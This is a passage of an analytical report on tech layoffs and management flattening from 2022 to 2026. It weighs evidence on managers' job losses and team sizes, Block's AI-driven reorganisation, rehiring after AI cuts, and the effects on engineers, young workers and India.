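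These figures cover the whole US economy, not just tech companies. TD Magazine's *Unbossing* (2024) cites Citigroup, a bank that cut its management layers from 13 to eight and removed 1,500 managerial roles. Tech's heavy cuts probably contributed to the 2023 figure, but so did flattening in other industries.

Counting managers is also difficult. Dawn's *Thinning out the ranks* (2024) defines middle managers in this analysis as non-executives who oversee employees. Live Data also found that people at manager level or above made up almost half of all layoffs in 2023, according to NYSSCPA, the New York accountants' society. Executives are unlikely to account for the whole difference between a third and a half. The broader group may include people with senior titles who supervise nobody. The rise since 2018 is more reliable than the exact shares, provided that Live Data counted people the same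 way throughout.

Another Live Data analysis found that the number of managers at US public companies fell by 6.1% between May 2022 and May 2025, and the number of executives by 4.6%, HR Brew reported. Most of the fall predates the current flattening, though commentators often cite it as evidence of that trend. In December 2024, Allwork.Space had already reported a fall of about 6%. *Big companies shrink manager, executive ranks*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives the same figure, measured from the end of 2021.

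The starting dates differ by a few months, so the two analyses don't show exactly what happened in early 2025, but they make a large additional fall before May of that year unlikely. A 6% reduction is also much smaller than the 44% in the arithmetic above. Companies became flatter only if they cut their other staff by less than 6%, which can't be determined from the figures for managers alone.

The trend towards larger engineering teams is older than both waves. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* found that the number of engineers per manager rose from 5.87 to 7.65 over nine years. The venture capital firm's newer *State of Talent Report* (2026) covers twelve large companies, including Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and puts their number at about 12, up 14% since 2019. Startups have about 15, up 34%.

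SignalFire's two reports give different figures for engineers per manager, perhaps because they cover different companies or define managers differently, but both show a gradual rise. If each manager has 14% more engineers, a company needs about 12% fewer first-level managers for the same number of engineers. The large companies took about seven years to make that change, which began before AI agents became common, although AI may have sped it up since.

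### Are managers losing more jobs in 2026?

There is no published figure for managers' share of tech layoffs in 2026. The closest substitute is a Gallup survey. James and Pendell, in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, report that managers made up 11% of Americans who were out of work because of a layoff in early 2026 and 9% of the workforce, a difference that was not statistically significant. Tech workers made up 13% of the laid-off group but only 6% of the workforce.

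The survey would miss managers who quickly found new jobs and those who stayed with their employer as individual contributors. It also covers every industry, so it can't rule out heavier losses among managers in tech. Its 11% figure doesn't show that managers' share has fallen since 2023, because Live Data's analysis counts white-collar workers, while Gallup's survey includes workers in shops, factories and restaurants. Still, the survey doesn't support the idea that companies were singling out managers in early 2026.

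Results from engineering departments are similarly mixed. LeadDev's *Engineering Leadership Report 2026* (2026) surveyed 600 engineering leaders, of whom 22% said the number of management jobs at their organisation had fallen and 19% said it had risen. Among those reporting a fall, 65% said it had significantly affected middle managers and 59% said the same of the managers directly above the engineers. Fewer reported a significant effect on senior managers, but that share had risen from 13% in 2024 to 23%.

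These are percentages of respondents, not jobs, so a startup that hired two managers counts as much as a large company that cut a thousand. They are consistent with heavy cuts at a few big employers but not with a general collapse in management jobs.

Gartner, a research and advisory firm, had predicted a larger decline. In 2024 it forecast that through 2026, 20% of organisations would use AI to flatten their structures and eliminate more than half of their middle-management positions. If those organisations were of typical size, at least a tenth of all middle managers would lose their positions.

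By the middle of 2026, Gartner's forecast looked much too high. Only 22% of LeadDev's respondents reported any fall in management jobs. For the forecast to hold, nearly all of their organisations would have had to use AI to remove more than half of their middle managers. Intel halved its management layers but did not credit AI. Google removed about a third of the managers of its smallest teams, not a third of all its managers. A survey of 15,000 professionals by the consulting firm Korn Ferry, cited in CNBC's *Middle Managers Are Getting Laid Off*, found that 41% worked for companies that had trimmed their management layers in 2025. Many companies are cutting layers, but few appear to be doing so on the scale that Gartner expected.

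Gallup's data on team size provide the best evidence that some employers have gone much further than others. According to Harter's *Span of Control*, the average number of direct reports per US manager rose 11%, from 10.9 in 2024 to 12.1 in 2025. But the median stayed at five to six, so the typical manager's team did not grow. Most of the increase in the average came from a rise of two percentage points in the share of managers with 25 or more direct reports.

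We would expect this pattern if a few employers had flattened drastically while the rest changed little. It doesn't show that AI was responsible, or that those employers were tech companies. Harter's figures also show that the average has risen by nearly half since 2013, not nearly doubled as Lichtenberg claims.

### What do larger teams do to staff and results?

The argument for giving each manager a larger team is that the company pays fewer managers and makes decisions faster. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the software consultancy Digiterre, told LeadDev that removing layers of management can speed up decisions, particularly where those layers mainly pass on information or blur responsibility. Such layers do little for the people below them, and a manager with two direct reports probably has time for more.

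Harter's research suggests that team size matters less than what the manager does. Gallup analysed 92,252 teams in 104 organisations. Among teams of up to 19 people, those more engaged in their work (more involved and enthusiastic) were more productive and lost fewer people. Among teams of 20 or more, the link between engagement and both productivity and staff turnover varied by industry. Large teams can perform well, but their performance is harder to predict.

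Engagement varied much more with regular feedback than with team size. Among employees who strongly agreed that they had received meaningful feedback in the past week, about seven in ten were engaged, whatever the size of their team, compared with a quarter of other employees. This doesn't prove that feedback caused the difference, because good managers may also do other things well and engaged employees may rate the same conversation more highly. Gallup also sells tools for choosing and training managers, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that the quality of managers is decisive.

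Feedback takes time, however. Harter recommends a conversation of 15 to 30 minutes with each employee every week. That takes 1.5 to 3 hours for a team of six and 3 to 6 hours for a team of twelve. For the 50 people on Meta's AI team, it would take 12.5 to 25 hours, or up to five-eighths of a 40-hour week. AI can prepare notes for these meetings, but having it attend in the manager's place would change their purpose.

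A further difficulty for Coinbase's player-coaches is doing their own work while managing more people. Nearly all American managers already do some work of their own, and Gallup found that it takes a median of 40% of their time. Managers who spend more than 40% are less engaged than the rest, and the gap widens as their teams grow. Many of them cope by leading small teams, and about three-quarters manage fewer than ten people. A company that gives managers more work of their own and larger teams removes that way of coping.

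Engineering managers are under pressure to manage more people and do more technical work. In LeadDev's survey, 29% of respondents had more direct reports than a year earlier and 16% had fewer. Hands-on technical work had increased for 37%, compared with 25% in 2025, and 45% were working longer hours. About a third of the managers were considering a return to individual work, up from 24% a year earlier. Not all of this reflects distress, since some managers like building things again now that AI makes it easier, as James Stanier of the software company Nordhealth said of himself.

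Gallup found that manager engagement across all industries and countries fell by five percentage points between 2024 and 2025, while engagement among individual contributors held fairly steady. Larger teams may have contributed, but so may job insecurity and pressure to cut costs. In a Gartner survey cited by Lichtenberg, 75% of human-resources leaders said managers were already overwhelmed by their growing responsibilities.

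The strongest argument for keeping middle managers is that they do work whose loss a company notices only later. Without them, junior staff lose the person who would have trained them and argued for their promotion, and have fewer management jobs to move up into. Lichtenberg reports that one in three human-resources leaders told researchers that restructuring around AI had caused their organisation to lose knowledge that the remaining staff couldn't replace. When Meta was removing layers of management in 2023, the management scholar Amber Stephenson (2023) warned that removing formal ranks can lead to conflict and unofficial hierarchies.

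Companies have also cut managers before and then replaced them. Jack Welch of General Electric helped make leaner management fashionable in the 1980s, but studies found that many of the cuts from that period were temporary, Fortune reported in February 2023. The number of middle managers grew again during the 1980s and 1990s. If AI has taken over much of managers' coordination work, tech companies should be able to hire more engineers without adding managers at the old rate. Most have not yet had to try, because their hiring is still weak.

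## How are teams being rebuilt around AI?

At the companies that have gone furthest, AI agents write much of a team's code and check most of it, while people decide what to build and approve the result. The best-documented case is Block, which owns the payments businesses Square and Cash App. It cut its staff by more than 40% in February 2026, and its business has kept growing since. But most of the changes it has clearly made are in how it writes software. Its larger plan, to have AI do the work of middle management, was at an early stage when its chief executive published it that spring. Some other employers have had to hire people to do work they had given to AI.

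### How work moves through a team

Suppose a payments company wants to let customers split a restaurant bill. In a conventional product team, a product manager finds out what customers need and writes a description of the feature. A designer draws the screens. Several engineers divide up the coding, and a colleague reads each change before it goes into the main program. Testers look for faults. If the feature fails after release, the engineer on call repairs it and the engineering manager answers for it to senior staff. The team might have eight people, and work on the feature is on hold much of the time because one person has to finish before another can start.

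A small team using AI agents might have two or three people. They specify what a new feature must do, which systems the agents may change and which tests the result must pass. Agents write the code, run the tests and fix any failures. Another AI tool checks the changes against the rest of the program. An engineer then reads the riskiest parts and decides whether to release the feature.

Block already handles some of its code this way. According to a May shareholder letter in Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), an AI tool called Builderbot was making 15% of the company's production code changes almost by itself in early April, with people deciding only whether to release them. People were more closely involved in the other 85% of changes, so most of Block's engineers were still working with AI rather than just approving what it did. Builderbot and other AI tools also reviewed more than 90% of all proposed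 changes.

When code is written faster, the delay moves to code review. If an engineer's weekly load rises from four changes to ten, at half an hour each, review takes five hours instead of two. AI reviewers can save most of that time, but they may miss the same faults as the AI that wrote the code, especially if both use the same model.

The person who approves a release is still responsible for it, even though they may have read little of the code. Block's collaboration platform, Buzz, addresses part of this problem. Agents join it as members alongside employees, and it logs each agent's actions under its own identity, according to PYMNTS's *Dorsey’s Block Turns AI Agents Into Real Employees* (2026). Managers can use the log to find which agent introduced a fault, but they still have to decide which person should have caught it.

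### Why Block cut 4,000 jobs

On 26 February 2026 Jack Dorsey told employees that Block would shrink from more than 10,000 people to just under 6,000. In his memo, quoted by NewsX, he wrote that the business was strong and that AI tools, "paired with smaller and flatter teams", had made a new way of working possible. In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* he added that a much smaller team using the company's own tools could do more, and do it better. He said he chose one large cut over several small ones because repeated rounds destroy morale and trust.

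*Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process* (Burleigh, 2026) summarises a podcast in which Dorsey later described the decision. Block's leaders experimented with AI tools over the holidays at the end of 2025 and came back convinced that the company should be smaller. They then asked how few people they needed to keep the service running, satisfy regulators, and meet their promises to investors while rebuilding the company around AI. They went from the idea to the layoffs in about three weeks. They kept some spare staff in case they had miscalculated, and Dorsey admitted that they had.

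Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance and operations chief, called the same decision the result of "a two-year journey" in an interview for *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026). The two accounts are compatible if Block spent two years building AI tools and three weeks deciding how many people to keep. Block had been using its own AI agent, goose, for about 18 months.

Ahuja said developers' productivity had risen 40% per engineer since September. With that improvement, 71 engineers can do the work of 100, which would justify cutting 29% of the engineers, but not more than 40% of the whole company. Block must therefore have expected the tools to keep improving, or already had more people than it needed.

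There is good evidence that Block had too many people. Dorsey acknowledged on X that the company had overhired during the pandemic because he had built separate organisations for Square and Cash App. Two days after the layoffs, the technology writer Om Malik argued that Dorsey was admitting a structural mistake but calling the fix an AI transformation (Malik, 2026). Dorsey answered such criticism by saying that he had corrected the duplication in 2024 and that the overhiring explanation didn't account for Block's expansion into lending and banking.

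Block had also been cutting jobs for years. It had 13,000 employees in late 2023 and cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*. Earlier in February 2026 it had begun another round, affecting up to a tenth of its staff, which Bloomberg called an "efficiency push". Futurism's *Block Heads* reported employees' complaints about that round, including that morale was the worst in four years. So Block was already cutting staff for efficiency when Dorsey attributed a much larger cut to AI.

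Ahuja responded to the charge of overhiring by telling critics to "look at the data" on gross profit per employee. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of what a company sells. The figure was about $500,000 per employee in 2019 and stayed there while Block grew to around 13,000 people. It then rose to $750,000 in 2024 and $1 million in 2025, and Block expected about $2 million in 2026.

That last doubling is very weak evidence of AI's effect. Cutting the staff from 10,000 to 6,000 raises gross profit per employee by two-thirds even if nobody works differently, and the 18% growth Block was forecasting accounts for the rest. The earlier rise is better evidence, since Block was earning more with fewer people before the big cut. But a company correcting its overhiring would show the same pattern.

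### The plan to replace middle management

Weeks after the layoffs, Dorsey published *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, an essay with Roelof Botha, an adviser at the venture capital firm Sequoia and a Block board member. They argue that layers of management exist mainly to carry information. A Roman officer could lead only a few soldiers, so the army needed officers above officers to pass reports up and orders down. Companies inherited this arrangement and its drawback. Small teams require more layers, which slow everything down.

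One proposal for Block is a "company world model", a continuously updated picture of what each team is building, what is delaying it and where the company's resources are going. AI would assemble this picture from messages, plans and code. Block's employees work remotely, so most of what they do leaves a written record. Anyone could consult the model instead of waiting for a manager to pass the information on.

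A second model would represent customers, based on their transactions. Software would use it to combine Block's existing services for a particular customer. For example, if a restaurant were heading for its usual seasonal dip, the software could put together a short-term loan, adjust the repayments and offer it before the owner looked for one. No product manager would have planned that offer. If the software needed a service that Block didn't have, that service would go on the list of things to build.

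Dorsey and Botha would reduce the company to three roles. Individual contributors build and run the systems. A "directly responsible individual" takes charge of one problem for perhaps 90 days, such as merchants leaving Square, and can draw on people from several teams. Player-coaches, whom Coinbase also wants, replace traditional managers and help their colleagues develop.

Under the essay's proposal, Block would divide a manager's job among colleagues and software. Player-coaches would still look after people, and directly responsible individuals would still decide priorities. This is less drastic than Munis (2026) suggested in describing the essay as a prediction that middle management would disappear completely.

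The weakest part of the plan is its reliance on written records. If two teams disagree and nobody writes it down, or a team reports progress it hasn't made, the model will be wrong, while a good manager might have noticed the problem. Dorsey and Botha accept that people must supply cultural context and make ethical or high-stakes decisions. They attribute the trouble Spotify, Zappos and Valve had with flatter structures to the lack of a technology that could do the coordinating. They give no results showing that Block's system can do it, and they warn that parts of the plan "will likely break before they work".

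The table separates what Block has put into practice from what it has only proposed.

| Part of the plan | Position by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A workforce more than 40% smaller | Carried out, with further cuts in November |
| Agents that write and review code | In use, with people approving releases |
| Agents that work alongside employees | In use through Buzz, which Block released in July |
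| AI that suggests actions to customers | In use in Cash App and Square |
| A world model that coordinates the company | Proposed; "early stages" in the essay |
| No permanent middle management | Proposed; "early stages" in the essay |

Ahuja expects companies to put AI agents on their organisation charts, but she told a conference that she had heard of only a couple doing so (Rogelberg, 2026, *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*).

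### What has happened at Block since

By mid-April, Block's engineers were each making more than 2.5 times as many production code changes as in January. In August, PYMNTS's *Block's AI Overhaul Starts Showing Up in Results* reported the same increase, 150% since the start of the year, so the growth had come by mid-April and then levelled off.

Some of the increase may have come from dismissing engineers who made fewer changes than average, which would raise the average without any help from AI. But that can't explain all of it, because even if 40% of the engineers had left and none of them had ever changed any code, the average would have risen by only two-thirds. A larger problem is that code changes vary enormously in size and value. Square also shipped 130 features in the first half of 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier, but features vary just as much.

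The extra speed did not visibly harm reliability at first. Block reported in its letter that incidents per code change were more than 70% lower in the first quarter than a year earlier. Most of that quarter came before the layoffs, but the company said the rate kept improving in the two months after them. It credited both AI and a wider reliability effort. The number of incidents probably fell by less than the rate, because there were more changes. If 40% of the engineers left and the rest each made 2.5 times as many changes, the total number of changes rose by half.

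Block's customers don't seem to have noticed much difference either way. Gross profit was growing at 24% a year in the last quarter before the cut, and it grew by 27%, 25% and 22% in the next three quarters. If Block had dismissed people it badly needed, it might have done worse by now, though problems from neglected systems and customers can take longer than nine months to appear. There is also no sign that faster coding has increased Block's growth.

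Profit has risen much faster. Adjusted operating profit, which leaves out restructuring and certain other costs, grew by 92% to $923 million in the third quarter. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributed this almost entirely to Cash App's lending, and noted that losses on loans and other transactions had risen by 66%. But the layoffs must have contributed too. Block expects them to save $800–900 million a year, or $200–225 million a quarter. That is about half of the $442 million increase, and the saving doesn't depend on AI having made anyone more productive.

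Block's product development costs fell by 17% in the second quarter from a year earlier, less than the cut in staff might suggest. The company may have made more of its cuts in other departments, and it was spending more on AI infrastructure. The layoffs also cost it $495 million by the end of September.

By mid-March, Block had rehired about four of the more than 4,000 people it laid off, according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026). One of them said the company had blamed the layoff on a "clerical error". Four rehires are too few to suggest that the plan had failed.

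The November layoffs are harder to reconcile with Dorsey's promise of a single decisive layoff. On 4 November, a day after announcing its strong third quarter, Block told some employees in customer operations, risk operations and training content that it was cutting their jobs. Baller Alert's account relies on an internal message seen by Business Insider. The message mentioned "using better tools to handle routine tasks" but did not specifically mention AI. Block has not disclosed how many people it dismissed and declined to comment. If better tools did make these jobs unnecessary, a single layoff was never possible, because a company whose tools keep improving will keep finding jobs to cut.

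Dorsey also has a commercial interest in Buzz, which Block intends to make money from. He told analysts that the small team behind it was evidence for the new way of working. In *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*, Adams (2026) reported Dorsey's claim that other businesses could copy the strategy. Salesforce was also selling its agents when it described what they had done for its own support department.

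### GitHub, Meta and Snowflake

*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) describes how a small team at GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of Rust, a programming language, and took about three and a half months. One engineer drove most of the work, with a team in support. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000, or about 15 cents a line, and estimated that the project would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

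If that team had been six people at $250,000 a year each, it would have cost between $1.5 million and $3 million, so the AI bill is small even if the estimate is generous. But rewriting a program suits agents unusually well, because the old version shows what the new one should do and engineers can run the two side by side to find mistakes. For a new product, somebody first has to work out what customers want, and AI agents save less of that time. The GitHub project shows that a few people can now do some very large engineering jobs, but not that every team could shrink by the same proportion.

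AI bills can also grow quickly once a whole company uses the tools. "The cost for AI was pretty reasonable until it wasn't," said Shelagh Glaser, finance chief of the chip-design software company Synopsys, at the conference Rogelberg covered. Heather Zorn, a vice president at Amazon, said there that her company tracks whether employees use AI and how much time it saves them, but that the ultimate measure is revenue growth. Block's reorganisation had not yet produced a clear gain by that measure.

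In 2026 Meta transferred about 7,000 existing employees to AI work, nearly as many as the 8,000 it laid off. Together the two groups made up almost a fifth of the 78,000 people it had employed in March. Unlike many of the redesigns that companies have announced, these transfers happened, but they create a new kind of team only if the employees use agents to do an existing job with fewer people. Some may be building AI products instead. Meta has set up at least one team with an unusual structure, an applied AI engineering group planned with 50 employees per manager.

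Snowflake, whose cloud software stores and analyses companies' data, has used job cuts to push its engineers towards AI. Layoffs can lead the remaining staff to use AI whether or not it helps, since few people will ignore a tool when they think their job depends on it. That makes figures on AI use hard to interpret. For example, Block reported that 100% of its employees were using AI tools in early April, weeks after it dismissed two in five of their colleagues.

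Cloudflare also reorganised around agents in 2026. Its co-founder Michelle Zatlyn told the same conference as Glaser that thousands of employees could now build software, and that the best builders were often in unexpected places. If she is right, these companies may gain as much from people outside engineering building software as from smaller engineering teams.

### Employers that needed people again

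Some companies have rehired workers after finding that AI could not do the work as well as they had expected. Journalists call this the "AI boomerang". Bussewitz (2026) describes several cases in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* but adds that nobody knows how common they are.

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, had relied on an AI chatbot for customer service, then began recruiting human representatives again in 2025. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that the company had gone too far in using the chatbot to cut costs.

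Ford's case is less clear, though it is often told in the same way. In June 2026 the carmaker said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control fell short of expectations. Some of those engineers already worked at Ford, and the figure doesn't show that the company had dismissed the people who used to do the work. Ford replied that AI, along with its technical expertise, had been important in improving quality. The tools could have helped and still fallen short if they catch many faults but experienced engineers have to judge the results.

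Hiring managers in finance, marketing, law and health care told the recruitment firm Robert Half that they had hired people for the same or similar jobs as those cut because of AI. They said the work needed human oversight, quality control or client relationships. Robert Half is paid to find staff for employers, so it benefits if companies conclude they cut too many jobs.

In a 2025 survey of senior executives by Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, 39% said they had made employees redundant because of AI. Of those, 55% admitted to wrong decisions about the redundancies, which is about one in five of all the executives surveyed. They may regret only some of the dismissals and still think the rest were right.

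International Business Times' *Businesses Are Learning the Cost of Rehiring AI-Driven Layoffs The Hard Way* (2026) gives an even higher figure, with 52% of American and British workers having encountered "AI rebounding", in which people return after losing their jobs to AI. That figure counts workers who have encountered rehiring, not workers who were rehired, so if a company of 1,000 people takes back one well-known colleague, all 1,000 may be included. The article also reports that returning employees often ask for higher pay and more job security. A company that rehires someone it dismissed pays severance and then perhaps a higher salary, which can easily cancel the saving from the layoff.

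### Teams after the 2022–2023 cuts

Companies also reorganised after the first wave of layoffs, but mostly had fewer people do the work in much the same way. Meta merged small teams and asked managers to become individual contributors. Fortune (2024) reported that Block capped its headcount and ended formal performance improvement plans. Dorsey told staff in late 2023 that Block had grown much faster than its sales, an ordinary description of overhiring.

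Some of what Block now presents as a response to AI began in that period. In 2024 its music service, Tidal, eliminated its product management roles, and Dorsey told staff to "build like a startup again". His later essay with Botha gives a new reason for doing without product managers.

The closest precedent for the size of Block's cut is Twitter, which Dorsey also co-founded. After buying the company in 2022, Elon Musk laid off about half of its 7,500 employees in the first round of cuts, according to Capital Brief. He was dealing with an expensive takeover and a weak business, and he had no AI agents to do the departing employees' work. Within days, Twitter asked some of those employees to return, so hasty rehiring is not unique to AI layoffs.

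Twitter suffered outages and lost advertisers, but it stayed online. This shows that a large internet company can run for some time with half its staff and no AI agents, so Block's survival is weak evidence for Dorsey's explanation. Block has done better than Twitter did, in that it has kept growing and released more features. The main change since 2022 is that the remaining engineers can hand much of the coding and checking to agents, while Twitter's engineers had to do it themselves or leave it undone.

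## Who lost jobs in each wave, and who was hired?

Recruiters and human resources staff were the most likely to lose their jobs in 2022. By the spring of 2023, companies had already begun dismissing engineers in disproportionate numbers, and engineers were the largest group in the cuts that Microsoft and Amazon reported to Washington state in 2025 and 2026. The two waves differ more in what happened to people afterwards than in who was dismissed. Most people who lost tech jobs in 2022 found work within three months, often for more money. People dismissed since 2025 are looking for work in an industry that is hiring far fewer people, especially new graduates.

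### Recruiters first, then engineers

Recruiters have little to do when a company stops hiring. In *How much have 2022 layoffs affected engineers vs. other departments?*, Lerner used lists of dismissed employees from 36 companies, most of them startups, to estimate how much harder layoffs hit recruiters than their colleagues. These companies cut about 19% of their staff between April and August 2022, including almost half of their recruiters and human resources staff but only 10% of their engineers.

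The lists that Layoffs.fyi collects include only people who chose to add their names. Peloton's list had 400 names after 2,800 layoffs. Lerner corrected for this by comparing the lists with departures recorded on LinkedIn, but the results are still rough. Salespeople supposedly made up 20% of the layoffs even though only 4% of salespeople lost their jobs, which would be possible only if nearly everyone at these companies worked in sales.

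A second sample supports the finding about recruiters. In *Who Was Affected by the 2022–2023 Tech Layoffs?*, Yosifova (2023) examined the LinkedIn profiles of 1,157 people who lost jobs at large tech companies between November 2022 and January 2023. Human resources and recruiting staff made up 27.8% of them and software engineers 22.1%. Recruiters use LinkedIn for work, so they were probably easier to find than engineers. Women made up 56% of the sample, although men hold about two-thirds of tech jobs. The heavy cuts in human resources, where most employees are women, probably explain part of the difference.

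By the spring of 2023, during the first wave, companies had turned to cutting engineers, before AI agents could do much of an engineer's work. Revelio Labs, which compiles workforce data from public sources, found that engineers accounted for nearly 20% of that year's tech layoffs but only 14% of tech employees (Mayer, 2023, *The layoffs are here for those who chose to 'learn to code'*). In September 2022, Revelio had found both recruiters and engineers over-represented in layoffs, recruiters about twice as much as engineers. Reyhan Ayas, the economist who led the research, said the earlier cuts reflected companies' plans for future hiring, while the later ones reflected their choice of products.

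### What the legal notices show

Layoff records are better for the second wave. The federal WARN Act requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and New York, New Jersey and Maine require 90, according to Vanderbilt Law School. In Washington state, Microsoft and Amazon filed lists of the jobs they were cutting.

The table compares these notices with Yosifova's sample. The Amazon figure comes from GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. The Microsoft figures come from Halverson for May 2025 and GeekWire for June.

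| Company | HR and recruiting, 2022–2023 sample | Engineers, 2022–2023 sample | Engineers, Washington notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 37% | 29% | about 26% (October 2025) |
| Microsoft | 39% | 13% | 41% (May 2025), 22% (June 2025) |
| Meta | 30% | 18% | – |
| Google | 16% | 35% | – |
| Twitter | 5% | 24% | – |

At Microsoft, engineers made up a much larger share of the cuts in 2025 than in the earlier sample. The company's May and June notices covered 1,985 and 305 jobs, and engineers made up 39% of the combined total. Part of the difference may come from geography, because Microsoft has its headquarters in Washington and develops many of its products there. Ford and Day reported that few of the jobs cut in May were in sales or marketing.

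Engineers made up nearly the same share of Amazon's layoffs in both waves. The October 2025 round also affected recruiters, lawyers, tax specialists and advertising sales staff. The next round, in January 2026, fell more heavily on technical jobs. GeekWire found that more than half of the 2,198 Washington jobs listed in the layoff notice were in Amazon's main product and engineering organisations, and that software development was again the largest category. The final number of layoffs may be lower, because employees who found another job at Amazon before their leaving date would stay.

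Three notices show where Meta made about half of its 8,000 layoffs in 2026. It gave notice of 1,395 job losses in King County, which includes Seattle, according to LayoffTracker's *Meta Platforms Inc* (2026). Miami Herald's *Meta to slash thousands more Bay Area jobs* reports 2,212 in Menlo Park, where the company has its headquarters, and 313 in nearby Sunnyvale.

Meta expanded quickly around Seattle during the pandemic, partly to develop virtual reality, and employed about 8,800 people there at its peak (The American Bazaar, 2026). The 2026 cut therefore removed at least 15% of its staff in the area, compared with 10% across the company. This suggests Meta was still reversing some of its metaverse spending, although the figures don't show which teams lost people.

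Engineers can make up a large share of layoffs without being at higher risk than other staff. If half of a company's employees are engineers, layoffs spread evenly across the company will also be half engineers. The Washington notices don't include the number of engineers each company employed there, so they can't show whether engineers were at higher risk. At Block, engineers made up less than 30% of those laid off but a larger share of the workforce, according to SignalFire. Engineers there were therefore less likely to be laid off than their colleagues, even though Block attributed its layoffs to tools that write code.

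The kind of employer also changed. Startups led the first wave, and big companies followed. Using Lee's tracker, SiliconANGLE (2023) listed 2022 cuts of 21,000 jobs at Amazon and Meta combined, 4,375 at Booking Holdings and 4,100 at Cisco. These four companies accounted for less than a fifth of that year's layoffs, while the four companies with the largest cuts in 2026 accounted for nearly half. A larger share of the people now looking for work therefore come from large, well-known employers, which often pay more than the companies that might hire them next.

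### Why are there fewer young people in tech?

The share of workers aged 21 to 25 at large public tech companies fell from 15% in January 2023 to 6.8% in August 2025, according to Pave, whose software helps companies set pay. At large private tech companies, their share fell from 9.3% to 6.8% (Burleigh, 2026, *Despite promises that AI will create more jobs*).

An age group shrinks without layoffs if too few people join it, so the fall that Pave found does not show that companies dismissed half of their young staff. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, of whom 1,500 are aged 21 to 25, spread evenly across those ages. If it hires nobody and nobody leaves for 31 months, slightly more than half of the 1,500 will turn 26. About 725 will still be in the age group, or 7% of the staff. A hiring freeze could therefore produce almost the whole fall. If nobody aged out of the group, the company would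 have to dismiss about 880 of its 1,500 youngest employees, and nobody else, to produce the fall through layoffs alone.

Tech companies still hire young people, but far fewer than in 2019. SignalFire estimates that hiring of new graduates and other beginners is about 65% below its 2019 level at twelve large tech companies and about 76% below it at early-stage startups. Total hiring at the large companies fell by only 25%, so beginners' share of new hires there has roughly halved. Before the pandemic, new graduates made up 15% of hires at the largest tech companies, according to Fortune (2025).

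Other evidence also suggests weaker hiring is the main cause. Fortune (2026) reported that a Harvard working paper covering 62 million workers found junior hiring at companies using AI fell by nearly 8% within six quarters because they created fewer positions, not because they fired people. The first-wave layoffs did not fall mainly on beginners either. People in Yosifova's sample averaged 11.9 years of work experience, and only 36% were in their twenties. They averaged 2.5 years in their jobs, so many had joined during the hiring boom, whatever their age.

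Weaker hiring alone can't explain how much the workforce aged. The average age at large public tech companies rose by about five years over a 2.6-year period, according to Fortune's *Silicon Valley's graying workforce* (2025). If nobody had joined or left, it would have risen by only 2.6 years. Younger employees must also have left faster than older ones, or companies must have hired people older than their existing staff.

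Part of the change may also come from Pave's sample. Pave collects data from more than 8,300 companies, according to KVIA, but probably only a small minority are large public tech companies, so one big employer joining or leaving the data could shift that group's average age. Across all the companies Pave covers, average age rose by 1.6 years in 33 months.

Matt Schulman, Pave's chief executive, suggests three possible reasons for the rise: layoffs affect junior staff more, investors now reward profit over training for the future, and AI is taking over some entry-level jobs, such as finding potential customers for a sales team. The first two reasons applied as much in 2023 as in 2026. Pave's comparison also begins just after the 2022 hiring boom, when tech companies probably had unusually many recent graduates, so some of the fall may be a return to normal.

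SignalFire describes a newer obstacle for beginners, who used to spend their first 12 to 18 months on routine code, tests and bug fixes while a senior colleague taught them how the company's systems worked. AI now does much of that routine work, and senior engineers spend more of their time reviewing code, so a beginner can slow a team down. Hiring fewer beginners saves companies money but may leave them short of experienced engineers in five or ten years.

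Some graduates have responded by starting companies. SignalFire found that 2025 graduates of leading American computer science programmes were twice as likely as the class of 2022 to call themselves founders, and 45% less likely to join a large tech company. SignalFire, which invests in startups, presents this as an opportunity, but some graduates may be calling themselves founders while they look for a job.

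### Job cuts in India

Large tech employers in India are either foreign companies such as Oracle and Amazon, which run engineering offices there, or IT services companies such as Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), which write and maintain software for clients around the world. IT services companies often charge according to how many people work on a project. If AI lets fewer people do the same work, clients may ask to pay less, so these companies can lose revenue even as they save on salaries. Outlook India's *Slow Death of IT Sector Jobs* (2026) says the industry has long provided white-collar jobs to the Indian middle class.

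In July 2025 TCS announced about 12,000 layoffs, more than Meta made in 2026 but only 2% of TCS's workforce. According to *Laying off workers because of AI is more of a fashionable excuse* (O'Brien, 2025), TCS presented the layoffs as part of becoming a "Future-Ready organization" that would use AI at scale for its clients and itself.

Business Today's *Tech layoffs in India in 2026* (2026) reported that more than 18,000 jobs were affected that year, at employers including Oracle, Cognizant, Nokia, Amazon, Qualcomm and PayPal. This figure doesn't clearly show that Indian job cuts rose sharply in 2026, because TCS alone had announced two-thirds as many a year earlier. It could also include jobs that people have not yet lost, since the article's headline calls them "at risk".

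Most of these employers are American, so sorting layoffs by a company's home country counts many Indian job losses as American. For example, Prokerala's *Global tech sector records over 1.63 lakh layoffs this year to date* (2026) reports that US-based companies made 88.6% of the year's enterprise-software cuts, but the share of affected workers based in the United States may be lower. In October, Oracle began another round of layoffs that reportedly affected up to 3,000 people in India, with product engineering teams among the worst hit, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Reshuffle* (2026).

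Some figures for India are guesses based on global plans. In November, reports that the German software company SAP was considering 10,000 job cuts led to an estimate that 1,600 of them would be in India. Gupta (2026), in *SAP Layoffs 2026*, explains that this assumes SAP would cut the same proportion of its 18,000 Indian employees as elsewhere. Companies rarely cut so evenly, and SAP might spare its Indian offices because salaries there are lower, or cut more jobs there if the work can be done by AI.

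### Finding another job

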